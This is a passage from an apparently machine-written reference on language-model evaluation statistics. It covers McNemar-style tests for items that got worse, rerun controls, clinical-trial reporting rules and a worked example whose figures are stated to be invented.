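Another study compared 16 languages and looked for a cultural explanation. The instructions tended to do more harm in languages whose speakers live in societies that accept large differences in power, but the correlation (0.47) fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.064). The cultural explanation remains tentative because the study covered only 16 languages and the reversal depends on the model. There is better evidence that an instruction can work in English and fail in another language, which is a reason for developers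 to test each language separately.

### Have any of these studies fully separated harm from noise?

A full test would need repeated runs of every item and a rerun control. The studies of steering vectors come close without repeated runs because the logits already give the probability of each answer, so a rerun would reveal only rounding noise. The same is true of the log-odds that Shapira and colleagues measured, and their random pruning adds a sham control that most of the other experiments lack. Using logits this way works only when the answer is a single token, such as A or B. These studies also report either averages or every change in the wrong direction, however small, so none of their figures counts the items that got worse by an amount that matters.

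A refusal or a piece of advice can take thousands of forms, so evaluators have to sample replies to estimate how often a model gives a good one. XSTest has 450 prompts, and sampling 50 replies to each from the original model, the fine-tuned model and a rerun of the original would produce 67,500 replies. Xu and Wu collected twice as many to compare three GPT models. Each additional copy of the fine-tuned model, trained with a different seed, would add 22,500.

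## When is the average enough?

Running every prompt dozens of times takes a lot of compute, and many decisions don't depend on which prompts got worse. The 450 prompts in XSTest represent a much larger set of possible requests. Few users will ever type one of them exactly, so a prompt that goes from pass to fail matters mainly as evidence about similar requests. Kübler and colleagues therefore treat benchmark items as random draws from a population of possible inputs, and try to estimate the model's average over that population.

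An average is also far easier to measure than a single item. Kübler and colleagues detected a fall of 0.79 percentage points by running each of 25,282 items once before and once after a change. Detecting a fall of 20 percentage points on one item can take 90 runs in each condition. Some items also flip when nobody has changed the model, so a count of losses from single runs is almost never zero. Random losses and gains tend to cancel out in the average.

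### Do losses outnumber gains?

To test for a fall in the average, Kübler and colleagues adapted a method that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the items that flipped. If the average over the population has not changed, a flipped item is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the number of losses should behave like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. For b losses and c gains, with n = b + c, the p-value is the chance of getting at least b heads in n tosses:

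p = [C(n, b) + C(n, b + 1) + … + C(n, n)] ÷ 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. McNemar's original version used an approximation and looked for changes in either direction. This one is exact and looks only for harm.

If 10 of 100 prompts flip, eight might go from pass to fail and two from fail to pass. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 possible outcomes, of which 45 contain eight heads, 10 contain nine and one contains ten. The p-value is therefore 56 ÷ 1,024, or 5.5%, which just misses the usual 5% standard. With 80 losses and 20 gains, the p-value would be less than one in a billion. The 90 prompts that didn't flip don't affect the p-value, so the same ten flips in a test of 1,000 prompts would give the same result, although the average would fall by 0.6 points instead of 6.

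Kübler and colleagues applied the test to compressed (or quantised) versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which store the model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time. The FP8 version stores its weights in 8 bits instead of 16. KV-FP8 keeps the original weights but uses 8 bits for the model's working memory of the text so far.

| Version | Items that flipped | Lost | Gained | Change in accuracy (points) | p-value |
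|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 8.71% | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| KV-FP8 | 9.03% | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | 0.00002 |

Only KV-FP8 had lost accuracy, but the two versions flipped almost the same number of items, so comparing their flip rates would not have revealed the difference in accuracy.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that compressing a model usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point, while as many as 13.6% of its answers flipped. Because a compressed model is supposed to replace the original without anyone noticing, they argued that evaluators should also measure how far its answers depart from the original's.

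As evidence that flips matter, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models' replies in 80 short conversations. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 out of 10 before compression and between 6.80 and 7.23 after it, depending on the method. But all six comparisons used the same baseline score, so if that score was high by chance, every compressed version would look worse. One compressed version of Llama 2 13B scored 0.35 points higher than the original, which they attribute to noise in the grading. Noise of that size could also explain much of the 70B model's decline. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that flips are only a warning, and that accuracy may be enough if the benchmark closely resembles the task.

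Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested a related measure, which compares a compressed model's token probabilities with the original's. Among the 17 compressed versions of a Qwen model that stayed closest to the original, the measure correlated strongly with how many answers changed (0.94) but not with the overall score (0.00). The pattern was similar but weaker for 16 versions of a second model. The measure didn't track the overall score partly because these versions scored nearly the same, which left little for any measure to predict. Among heavily compressed versions, those further from the original did tend to score lower.

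Kübler and colleagues' more basic objection is that there is "no principled way" to state a null hypothesis about flips. The null hypothesis for the average is precise, namely that half of all flips are losses. But the null hypothesis for the flip rate can't be a rate of zero, since an identical rerun produces some flips, and their number depends on the hardware, the software and the temperature.

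This is right about single runs, but repeated runs allow an equally precise null hypothesis, that no item's pass probability has changed. Xu and Wu tested it by shuffling each item's runs, and found reliable losses even where the average had risen. McNemar's test can't detect such losses, so FP8's p-value of 0.60 shows only that losses did not clearly outnumber gains. FP8 flipped more than six times as many items as an identical rerun did, so some of its 1,095 losses are probably real.

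### Small shifts and borderline cases

Even real losses may be small. Dutta and colleagues found that answers were most likely to change when the model had only slightly preferred one option to another. The model's preference tended to be weaker when its answer was wrong, so compressing Llama 2 70B to 4 bits changed 13.2% of its wrong answers and only 5.0% of its right ones. This helps explain why there are often about as many gains as losses.

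*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports a similar result for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Gemma 4 31B lost 14.5% of 121,305 test items and gained 2.9%. Most of the lost items were ones the raw model had got right only weakly. The average fell by 11.6 points, which was enough to show the damage without counting losses.

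When many cases are borderline, a count can make a small general effect look like a large effect on a few items. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 answers on a scale of 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 70, and the scores are roughly normally distributed with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10. If an intervention lowers every score by two points, about 53 answers that had passed will now fail. Someone who saw only the passes and fails would conclude that the intervention badly damaged 53 answers and did not affect the other 947, although every answer lost the same two points.

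Medical statisticians make this objection to counting "responders", patients whose improvement passes some threshold. In *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*, Liu, Senn and Howard (2025) simulated a trial of an Alzheimer's drug in which every patient declined, but the drug reduced each patient's decline by half a point. They counted a decline as meaningful if it was at least 0.75 points, and about 15 percentage points fewer patients had a meaningful decline on the drug. (Normal curves with the means and spread they give would produce a gap of 22 points.) A family could easily think that the drug had helped 15 patients in 100 and done nothing for the rest.

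Counting responders also discards information. Snapinn and Jiang (2007), in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, calculated that a trial needs 526 patients per group to detect a difference in means of 0.2 standard deviations. It needs 827 if researchers count responders using the best possible threshold, and 4,053 if they use a threshold that few patients reach. But Snapinn and Jiang accept that the mean is a poor summary when treated patients' outcomes are more spread out, as in the studies that Bergin reviewed.

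Repeated runs don't remove the threshold problem. Suppose every item's pass probability falls from 0.70 to 0.55. With 50 runs in each condition, about a third of the items will show a drop of at least 0.2, the minimum that Xu and Wu required, and listing them would suggest serious damage to a third of the test. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the spread of the observed changes with the spread expected from noise alone, which here is a standard deviation of about 0.10. If the two match, the items may all have changed by about the same amount, and the mean change describes them well.

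Some thresholds are real, though, and Liu and colleagues allow a possible exception for outcomes that have only two values to begin with. A model either gives someone working instructions for a weapon or doesn't, and a company's software either can or can't read the model's reply. In these cases, crossing the threshold is what matters to the people affected.

### Losses that gains don't offset

An ordinary average gives every item the same weight. In the *PSYCHOSAFE* experiment, a long system prompt made the model refuse 39 more unsafe prompts and 27 more harmless ones, a net gain of 12. Subtracting one count from the other treats refusing a harmless request as exactly as bad as answering an unsafe one. If it is half as bad, the net gain rises to 25.5 (39 − 13.5), but if it is twice as bad, perhaps because the people refused were in crisis, the system prompt did more harm than good (39 −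 54 = −15). An evaluator could calculate a weighted average, but people disagree about the weights, and publishing both counts lets readers apply their own.

Gains and losses may also fall on different users, even when they nearly cancel out. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 repeatedly rewrite prompts for smaller models. On 49 questions about the legal rule against hearsay, GPT-4o-mini gained eight correct answers and lost nine. They ran each prompt, including the original, only once, so some of the 17 changes may be noise. In one exploratory test, showing GPT-5 which answers its last edit had fixed or broken reduced the number of changed answers by about 40%, but did not raise accuracy on new questions. Tracking losses may therefore make a system more predictable without making it more accurate on average.

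For some users, the items are also the whole population rather than a sample. If a company's software sends the same few hundred prompts every day, each prompt that the model no longer handles correctly after the intervention is a fault in the company's product.

Losses can also cluster in one kind of prompt. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average on Xu and Wu's general knowledge test rose by 2.3 points, but the score on its 57 medical questions fell by 3.2. The score on its four military science questions fell by 27.5 points. Each question was run 50 times, so noise is unlikely to explain a drop that large, but four questions are far too few to judge a whole subject.

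Kübler and colleagues propose a second test for this problem. For each benchmark, they calculate how many standard errors the share of losses among the flips is above one half. They then compare the largest result with the largest result in simulations where each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. This accounts for how often at least one of several benchmarks will look bad by chance.

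One of their compressed models lost 577 items and gained 549, which is no evidence of an overall decline (p = 0.21). But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lost 17 and gained four, and the second test gave p = 0.014. They tested six compressed versions of the same model, so one result at that level could still be luck. Testing the model on new science questions would be a good way to find out.

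### Do losses carry over to reworded prompts?

If a model gets worse on one prompt, we want to know whether it has also got worse on similar ones. The best available evidence is indirect. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 families of four simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The tasks in a family differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. The researchers ran 18 models six times on each prompt.

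Failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. Kelly and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if failing one prompt doesn't predict failing the others and 1 if a model passes or fails each family as a whole. For the 12 best models, the correlation was between 0.09 and 0.20. When one of these models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on just one prompt and got the other three right on all six runs.

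Different models often failed the same prompt, so these failures weren't simply noise. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Of the 108 runs on that version, 78 failed, compared with 11 failures across the other three versions combined. Something about that version was hard for the models, even though people had checked that its logic was the same as the others'.

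The study measured failures, and losses after an intervention might carry over from one variant to another more often. For example, a system prompt that makes a model wary of medical questions could affect every wording of them. Kelly and colleagues also kept a variant only if at least one of seven models had failed it, which could have made failures within a family look more or less related than they are.

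*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports a similar problem in a different kind of test. Rewording multiple-choice items changed some of a small model's answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with almost no net change in accuracy. The model sometimes changed its answer even when the two versions were virtually identical.

If losses behave like these failures, an evaluator should count them over a class of prompts instead of relying on single wordings. A standard formula from questionnaire design, known as Spearman–Brown, shows how much this helps. If m prompts from a class have an intraclass correlation of ρ, the expected correlation between their average and the average of m new prompts from the same class is

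mρ ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The following figures use ρ = 0.15, which is in the middle of the range that Kelly and colleagues found.

| Prompts in the class | Correlation with a new set of the same size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.90 |

A loss on one prompt poorly predicts what will happen when a user rewords the request, but an average over 20 to 50 prompts predicts it fairly well. Broad classes of prompts will need more, since their prompts have less in common than four versions of one puzzle. Evaluators should also define the classes before they see the results, because otherwise they could define a class to fit whichever prompts happened to fail.

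### Which decisions need a count?

A researcher who wants to rank five ways of reducing sycophancy can usually rely on the mean change, with a paired test such as McNemar's to show whether the differences are larger than noise. Counting the items that got worse would be less precise, and the result would depend on the threshold. The mean change in sycophancy is not enough when a method scores well by damaging something else, as when training against sycophancy made Llama 3.1 less likely to accept corrections. The researcher then needs a second average for the other behaviour, but doesn't need to know which items changed.

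Approving a release requires more detail, because one bad class of prompts may be enough to delay it. The developer needs to know the change in each important class and to set a stricter limit for classes where a failure could seriously hurt someone. Averages can also hide a product's heaviest users. Xu and Wu cite Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who said that before the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, the team had concentrated on average and median usage and missed cases where usage was much higher. That mistake was about how much people would use the model, but the same thing could happen with the quality of its answers.

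An evaluator who wants to protect a particular group, such as people who write in Japanese or ask about self-harm, needs a large sample of that group's prompts. The average over those prompts may then be enough. Counting the losses across the whole benchmark would not help much, because most of them could be on other people's prompts.

Individual items matter most to researchers who want to know why an intervention does harm. They need specific prompts that got worse, confirmed by repeated runs, so they can look inside the model or change one detail at a time. A loss that doesn't carry over to similar prompts can be especially useful, because the similar prompts serve as controls. In the family of spatial puzzles, most models solved three versions and most failed the other one, so whatever makes that version hard must lie in the few details that differ.

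## What should an evaluation report?

Readers can't judge whether losses matter if the evaluator publishes only the average result. Medical researchers have had detailed rules for reporting harm since 2004. The equivalent guidance for language models is newer and mostly voluntary.

### How clinical trials report harm

CONSORT is a checklist of what authors should report about a randomised trial. Its 2010 version had only one item on harm, and authors often ignored the more detailed extension from 2004. Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023), in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, replaced that extension. They drew on reviews of 522 trials, which had reported the items on the old list between 9% and 69% of the time. (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 editable checklist*, have since updated the main checklist.)

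Under the new rules, authors state how many people in each group they analysed for harm, and they report zero if they found no harms. Junqueira and colleagues advise against leaving out harms that fall below some threshold, such as those affecting fewer than 5% of participants, because researchers often choose the threshold after seeing the results. They also advise against calling a treatment "safe", since readers may think it does no harm.

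The checklist doesn't require authors to report the share of patients who reliably deteriorated, though they may, and few therapy trials publish that figure.

### Guidance on evaluating language models

NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests in January 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes its advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". Reporting both for each version of a model would let readers count the gains and losses, but "consider" makes this a weak requirement.

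The Princeton researchers, who tested 14 models and ran each task five times, want NIST to go further. They recommend reporting how much the results on each task vary between runs, the worst outcomes, and how severe the failures are. Two models with the same accuracy can differ a lot in practice. If a model always fails the same tasks, its developer can work on them, but unpredictable failures are much harder to work on. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish a badly formatted reply from a deleted database.

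The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample. Its guidance doesn't cover behavioural tests or the interpretation of results.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its interval runs from 74% to 89%. Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is too cautious a test when both answered the same questions. The post uses this test when it says that a second model scoring 87 may be no better. Kübler and colleagues calculate that if accuracy is about 50% and a tenth of the items flip between right and wrong, treating the two scores as independent overstates the uncertainty of the difference by a factor of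 about 2.2.

Software engineering researchers have written some of the most detailed advice on randomness. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends repeating experiments, justifying the number of repeats and, if scores vary between runs, reporting the spread for each item. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) proposes a minimum standard that requires three quantities: how well a system performs, how much its performance varies, and how precisely the evaluator has measured it. All three quantities describe a single system, so they don't show which items changed between two versions.

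Two other proposals come closer. The checklist in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) includes the noise floor, which evaluators measure by repeating a fixed set of tests before the main study, much like a rerun control. *Beyond the Mean* recommends publishing the "churn rate", the share of items that reliably changed in either direction. But a churn rate of 21% could mean that nearly all the changed items improved or that nearly all got worse. None of the guidance described here would require evaluators to report how many items got worse.

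### What developers publish now

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited 101,843 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the outside groups gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave none. The audit relied on a community database, so some of the missing settings may appear in developers' own documents.

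System cards contain more detail. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives average scores for separate categories of harmful prompt, and its card for GPT-6 Astra gives the totals from the replayed coding tasks (34 serious flags for Astra, 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol). But the totals don't show how many of Astra's 34 flags were on tasks that Sol had handled properly. The number could be anywhere from 0 to 34, and someone with the task-level results could find it by comparing the two models on each task.

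### A minimum for any study

The two-tier standard below is this reference's own proposal. The first tier applies to any study that claims an intervention improved a model's behaviour.

| What to report | The error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Mean change, with a paired confidence interval | Mistaking noise for improvement, or overlooking a real change by treating the two scores as independent |
| Number of items gained and number lost | Assuming that a small net change means little changed |
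| The same two numbers from a rerun control | Blaming the intervention for flips that would have happened anyway |
| How the items were selected | Mistaking regression to the mean for progress or harm |
| The result for every item in every run | Forcing readers to accept the evaluator's choice of threshold, denominator and weights |

The control requires three runs of each item instead of two. It captures flips from sampling, rounding, silent updates and expert routing (sending each token through only some of a model's components) together. *Randomness in large language models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) lists expert routing as a further cause.

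The per-item results should include the settings, the time of each reply and the model name that the provider's API returned with it, as the archive that Xu and Wu released does. If the returned name changes halfway through a test, that strongly suggests the provider switched models.

### A fuller standard for release decisions

A developer deciding whether to release a change to many users needs more than this. The second tier adds six elements.

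1. Repeated runs of every item. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that single-run scores for AI agents varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and that the variation persisted at temperature zero. If a whole benchmark moves that much by chance, one run of one item proves very little.
2. A minimum effect size, fixed in advance. Otherwise, an evaluator can choose the threshold that gives the most convenient answer. Raising Xu and Wu's threshold from 0.20 to 0.25 would have halved the share of olympiad problems that got worse between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, from 6% to 3%.
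3. The shares of items that got reliably better, got reliably worse, stayed equivalent or remain undetermined. Without the last category, an item with too few runs looks the same as an item that the intervention left alone.
4. A breakdown by class of prompt and by severity. The evaluator should define both before the test. The breakdown stops gains on trivial prompts from hiding losses on dangerous ones.
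5. A sham control. This prevents the evaluator from blaming an instruction for damage that any text of the same length would do.
6. Several training seeds, if the intervention involves training. One unlucky copy can make a good method look harmful, and one lucky copy can do the reverse.

The minimum effect size only sorts items into categories, and readers can still find the smaller changes in the released results. It therefore avoids the concern behind Junqueira and colleagues' advice against thresholds, which is that authors use them to leave harms out.

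### A worked report

Suppose a developer writes a system prompt telling a model not to give in when users dispute a correct answer. An evaluator writes 400 new prompts without testing any beforehand. In 160, a user disputes a correct answer without giving a reason. In 120, a user corrects a wrong answer with sound evidence. The other 120 are ordinary questions.

The model answers each prompt 20 times without the system prompt, 20 times with it, and 20 more times without it as a rerun control, for a total of 24,000 responses. The evaluator runs the three conditions in random order so that an unannounced model update would affect them all about equally. The minimum effect size is 0.2, and the evaluator uses the same item-by-item test as Xu and Wu, with the same 5% limit on false discoveries. All the figures are invented.

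| Prompts | Before | Rerun control | After | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure (160) | 52.5% | 53.0% | 78.6% | +26.1 (21.1 to 31.1) |
| Corrections (120) | 95.0% | 94.5% | 77.5% | −17.5 (−21.5 to −13.5) |
| Ordinary (120) | 92.0% | 91.5% | 92.0% | 0.0 (−1.2 to 1.2) |
| All (400) | 77.1% | 77.0% | 82.3% | +5.2 (2.2 to 8.2) |

The overall average rose by 5.2 points, while the control moved by 0.1. Many developers would release the system prompt on this evidence alone. The next table counts items. Its first two columns use only the first run of each kind, as a study following the minimum standard might.

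| Prompts | Gained / lost | Gained / lost in control | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Equivalent | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 56 / 13 | 20 / 22 | 64 | 0 | 50 | 46 |
| Corrections | 4 / 25 | 5 / 6 | 0 | 25 | 60 | 35 |
| Ordinary | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| All | 65 / 43 | 30 / 33 | 64 | 25 | 210 | 101 |

The model lost 43 prompts in total, against 33 in the control, and a difference of ten could easily be luck. The problem appears only in the breakdown by class, where the model lost 25 correction prompts, against six in the control. It lost fewer pressure prompts than the control did, which kept the total down. Evaluators who report only the minimum should therefore still break down the counts by class if they can.

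The repeated runs confirm that the intervention made some items worse, and all 25 of the reliably worse items are correction prompts. The same test found no reliable changes between the first set of runs and the control. About four of the 89 flagged items could be false alarms.

The evaluator had also marked 40 of the correction prompts in advance as severe, such as those where a user corrects a wrong drug dose. Eleven of these got reliably worse, compared with 14 of the other 80. That is a higher rate, but the numbers are too small to show that the system prompt does more harm on severe prompts.

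A one-sentence summary could read: "The system prompt raised the average by 5.2 points; 16% of prompts got reliably better, 6% got reliably worse (in all of these the user made a sound correction), 53% were equivalent and 25% were undetermined." The evaluator may conclude that the system prompt helps the model resist pressure but makes it worse at accepting good evidence. There was no sham prompt, so we can't tell whether the wording or just the extra text caused the declines. The developer would probably add an instruction to accept sound evidence, then test the new version on fresh correction prompts.

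### What 20 runs can't detect

Because the example is invented, we can check the results against the truth. The figures assume that the system prompt made 60 correction prompts worse, lowering the pass probability from 0.9 to 0.4 on 30 of them and from 0.9 to 0.7 on the other 30. The test flagged only 25, and at these sample sizes we would expect about nine in ten of those to come from the group with the larger drop.

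| Fall in pass probability | Chance that the test flags it |
|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.7 | 8% |
| 0.9 to 0.6 | 25% |
| 0.9 to 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 to 0.4 | 75% |
| 0.9 to 0.3 | 92% |

The minimum effect size of 0.2 made no difference here, because a prompt had to lose at least seven of its 20 passes for the drop to be statistically significant. The evaluator should describe the 25 prompts as those the test could identify, not as all the prompts that got worse.

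Rare failures are even harder to detect. A prompt whose rate of unsafe replies rose from 1% to 3% would pass all 20 runs more than half the time, and the evaluator would probably call it equivalent. The class average can help if many prompts share the problem. Over 120 prompts with 20 runs each, the same rise would take the expected number of unsafe replies from 24 to 72, far more than chance would explain.

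### What would it cost?

The cost depends mostly on how long the replies are. Based on the averages Xu and Wu published, their 135,000 requests used about 230 million tokens. The 100 olympiad problems accounted for slightly more of those tokens than the 500 general knowledge questions. At 1,500 tokens per request, the worked example would use 36 million tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million, that would cost $360, plus the cost of grading.

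Agents are much more expensive to test. The 60,000 attempts in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per attempt. At that rate and the same assumed price, 24,000 attempts would cost about $100,000. Few outside evaluators could pay that for every release, and the International Network considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

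One way to save money is to test in two stages, repeating only the items whose results are uncertain. Suppose the evaluator in the example wants 50 runs per prompt before and after the change. Leaving out the control, that takes 40,000 responses. A two-stage design would work like this:

1. Run every prompt five times before and five times after, for 4,000 responses.
2. Set aside the prompts that passed all ten runs. In the example there would be about 213.
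3. Run the remaining 187 or so another 50 times in each condition, for about 18,700 responses.
4. Calculate the changes from the second stage alone, to avoid regression to the mean.

The total is about 22,700 responses, a reduction of 43%. A rerun control in the second stage would also need fewer responses, since it would cover only the selected prompts.

Kübler and colleagues provide some support for this approach. They show that removing items on which two versions agree doesn't weaken a test for a fall in the average. An evaluator has to predict which items those will be. By predicting them, Kübler and colleagues cut the benchmark MMLU-Pro almost in half while keeping most of the items that flipped. But they studied compressed models, where most flips are borderline cases. A new system prompt could change answers that the model used to give with confidence.

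The first stage will also miss some losses. About three of the 30 prompts whose pass rate fell from 0.9 to 0.7 would pass all ten runs and drop out. A prompt whose failure rate rose from 1% to 3% would drop out about 82% of the time. Evaluators should run a random sample of the dropped prompts the full number of times to estimate how many losses the first stage missed.

Another option is Ortin's adaptive sampling, which keeps running an item until its confidence interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. With a target width of 0.10, an item that passes half the time needs about 380 runs, while one that passes every time can stop after 35. This works well for measuring averages but stops too early for rare failures, since a prompt that fails 3% of the time has about a one in three chance of passing 35 runs in a row.

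### Publishing results without giving away the test

Developers have good reasons not to publish every prompt. Some contain dangerous information or working jailbreaks, and public prompts can end up in the training data of later models. The Canadian post suggests different levels of access for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the model's developer. It also recommends keeping a large part of each test set private.

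Per-item results don't have to include the text of the prompts. Readers can recalculate every count in the worked example from a table that lists each prompt's anonymous number, class, severity and passes in each condition. Outsiders couldn't use the table to check whether the prompts were well written or the grades were correct, so a trusted body would need access to the full text.

Publishing a list of damaged items could also tempt a developer to train the model on the 25 lost prompts until it passes them all, then report that nothing got worse. That training might not help users who word their corrections differently, because the result on one prompt is often a poor predictor of results on similar ones.

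An evaluator can guard against this by keeping half the prompts in each class private. If the model later improves on the published correction prompts but not on the private ones, the developer has probably tuned it to the published list. Each time the developer sees a score on the private half and adjusts the model, later scores on that half become a little less independent of the training. The evaluator should write new prompts for each class from time to time, and also run the old model on them to get a new baseline.
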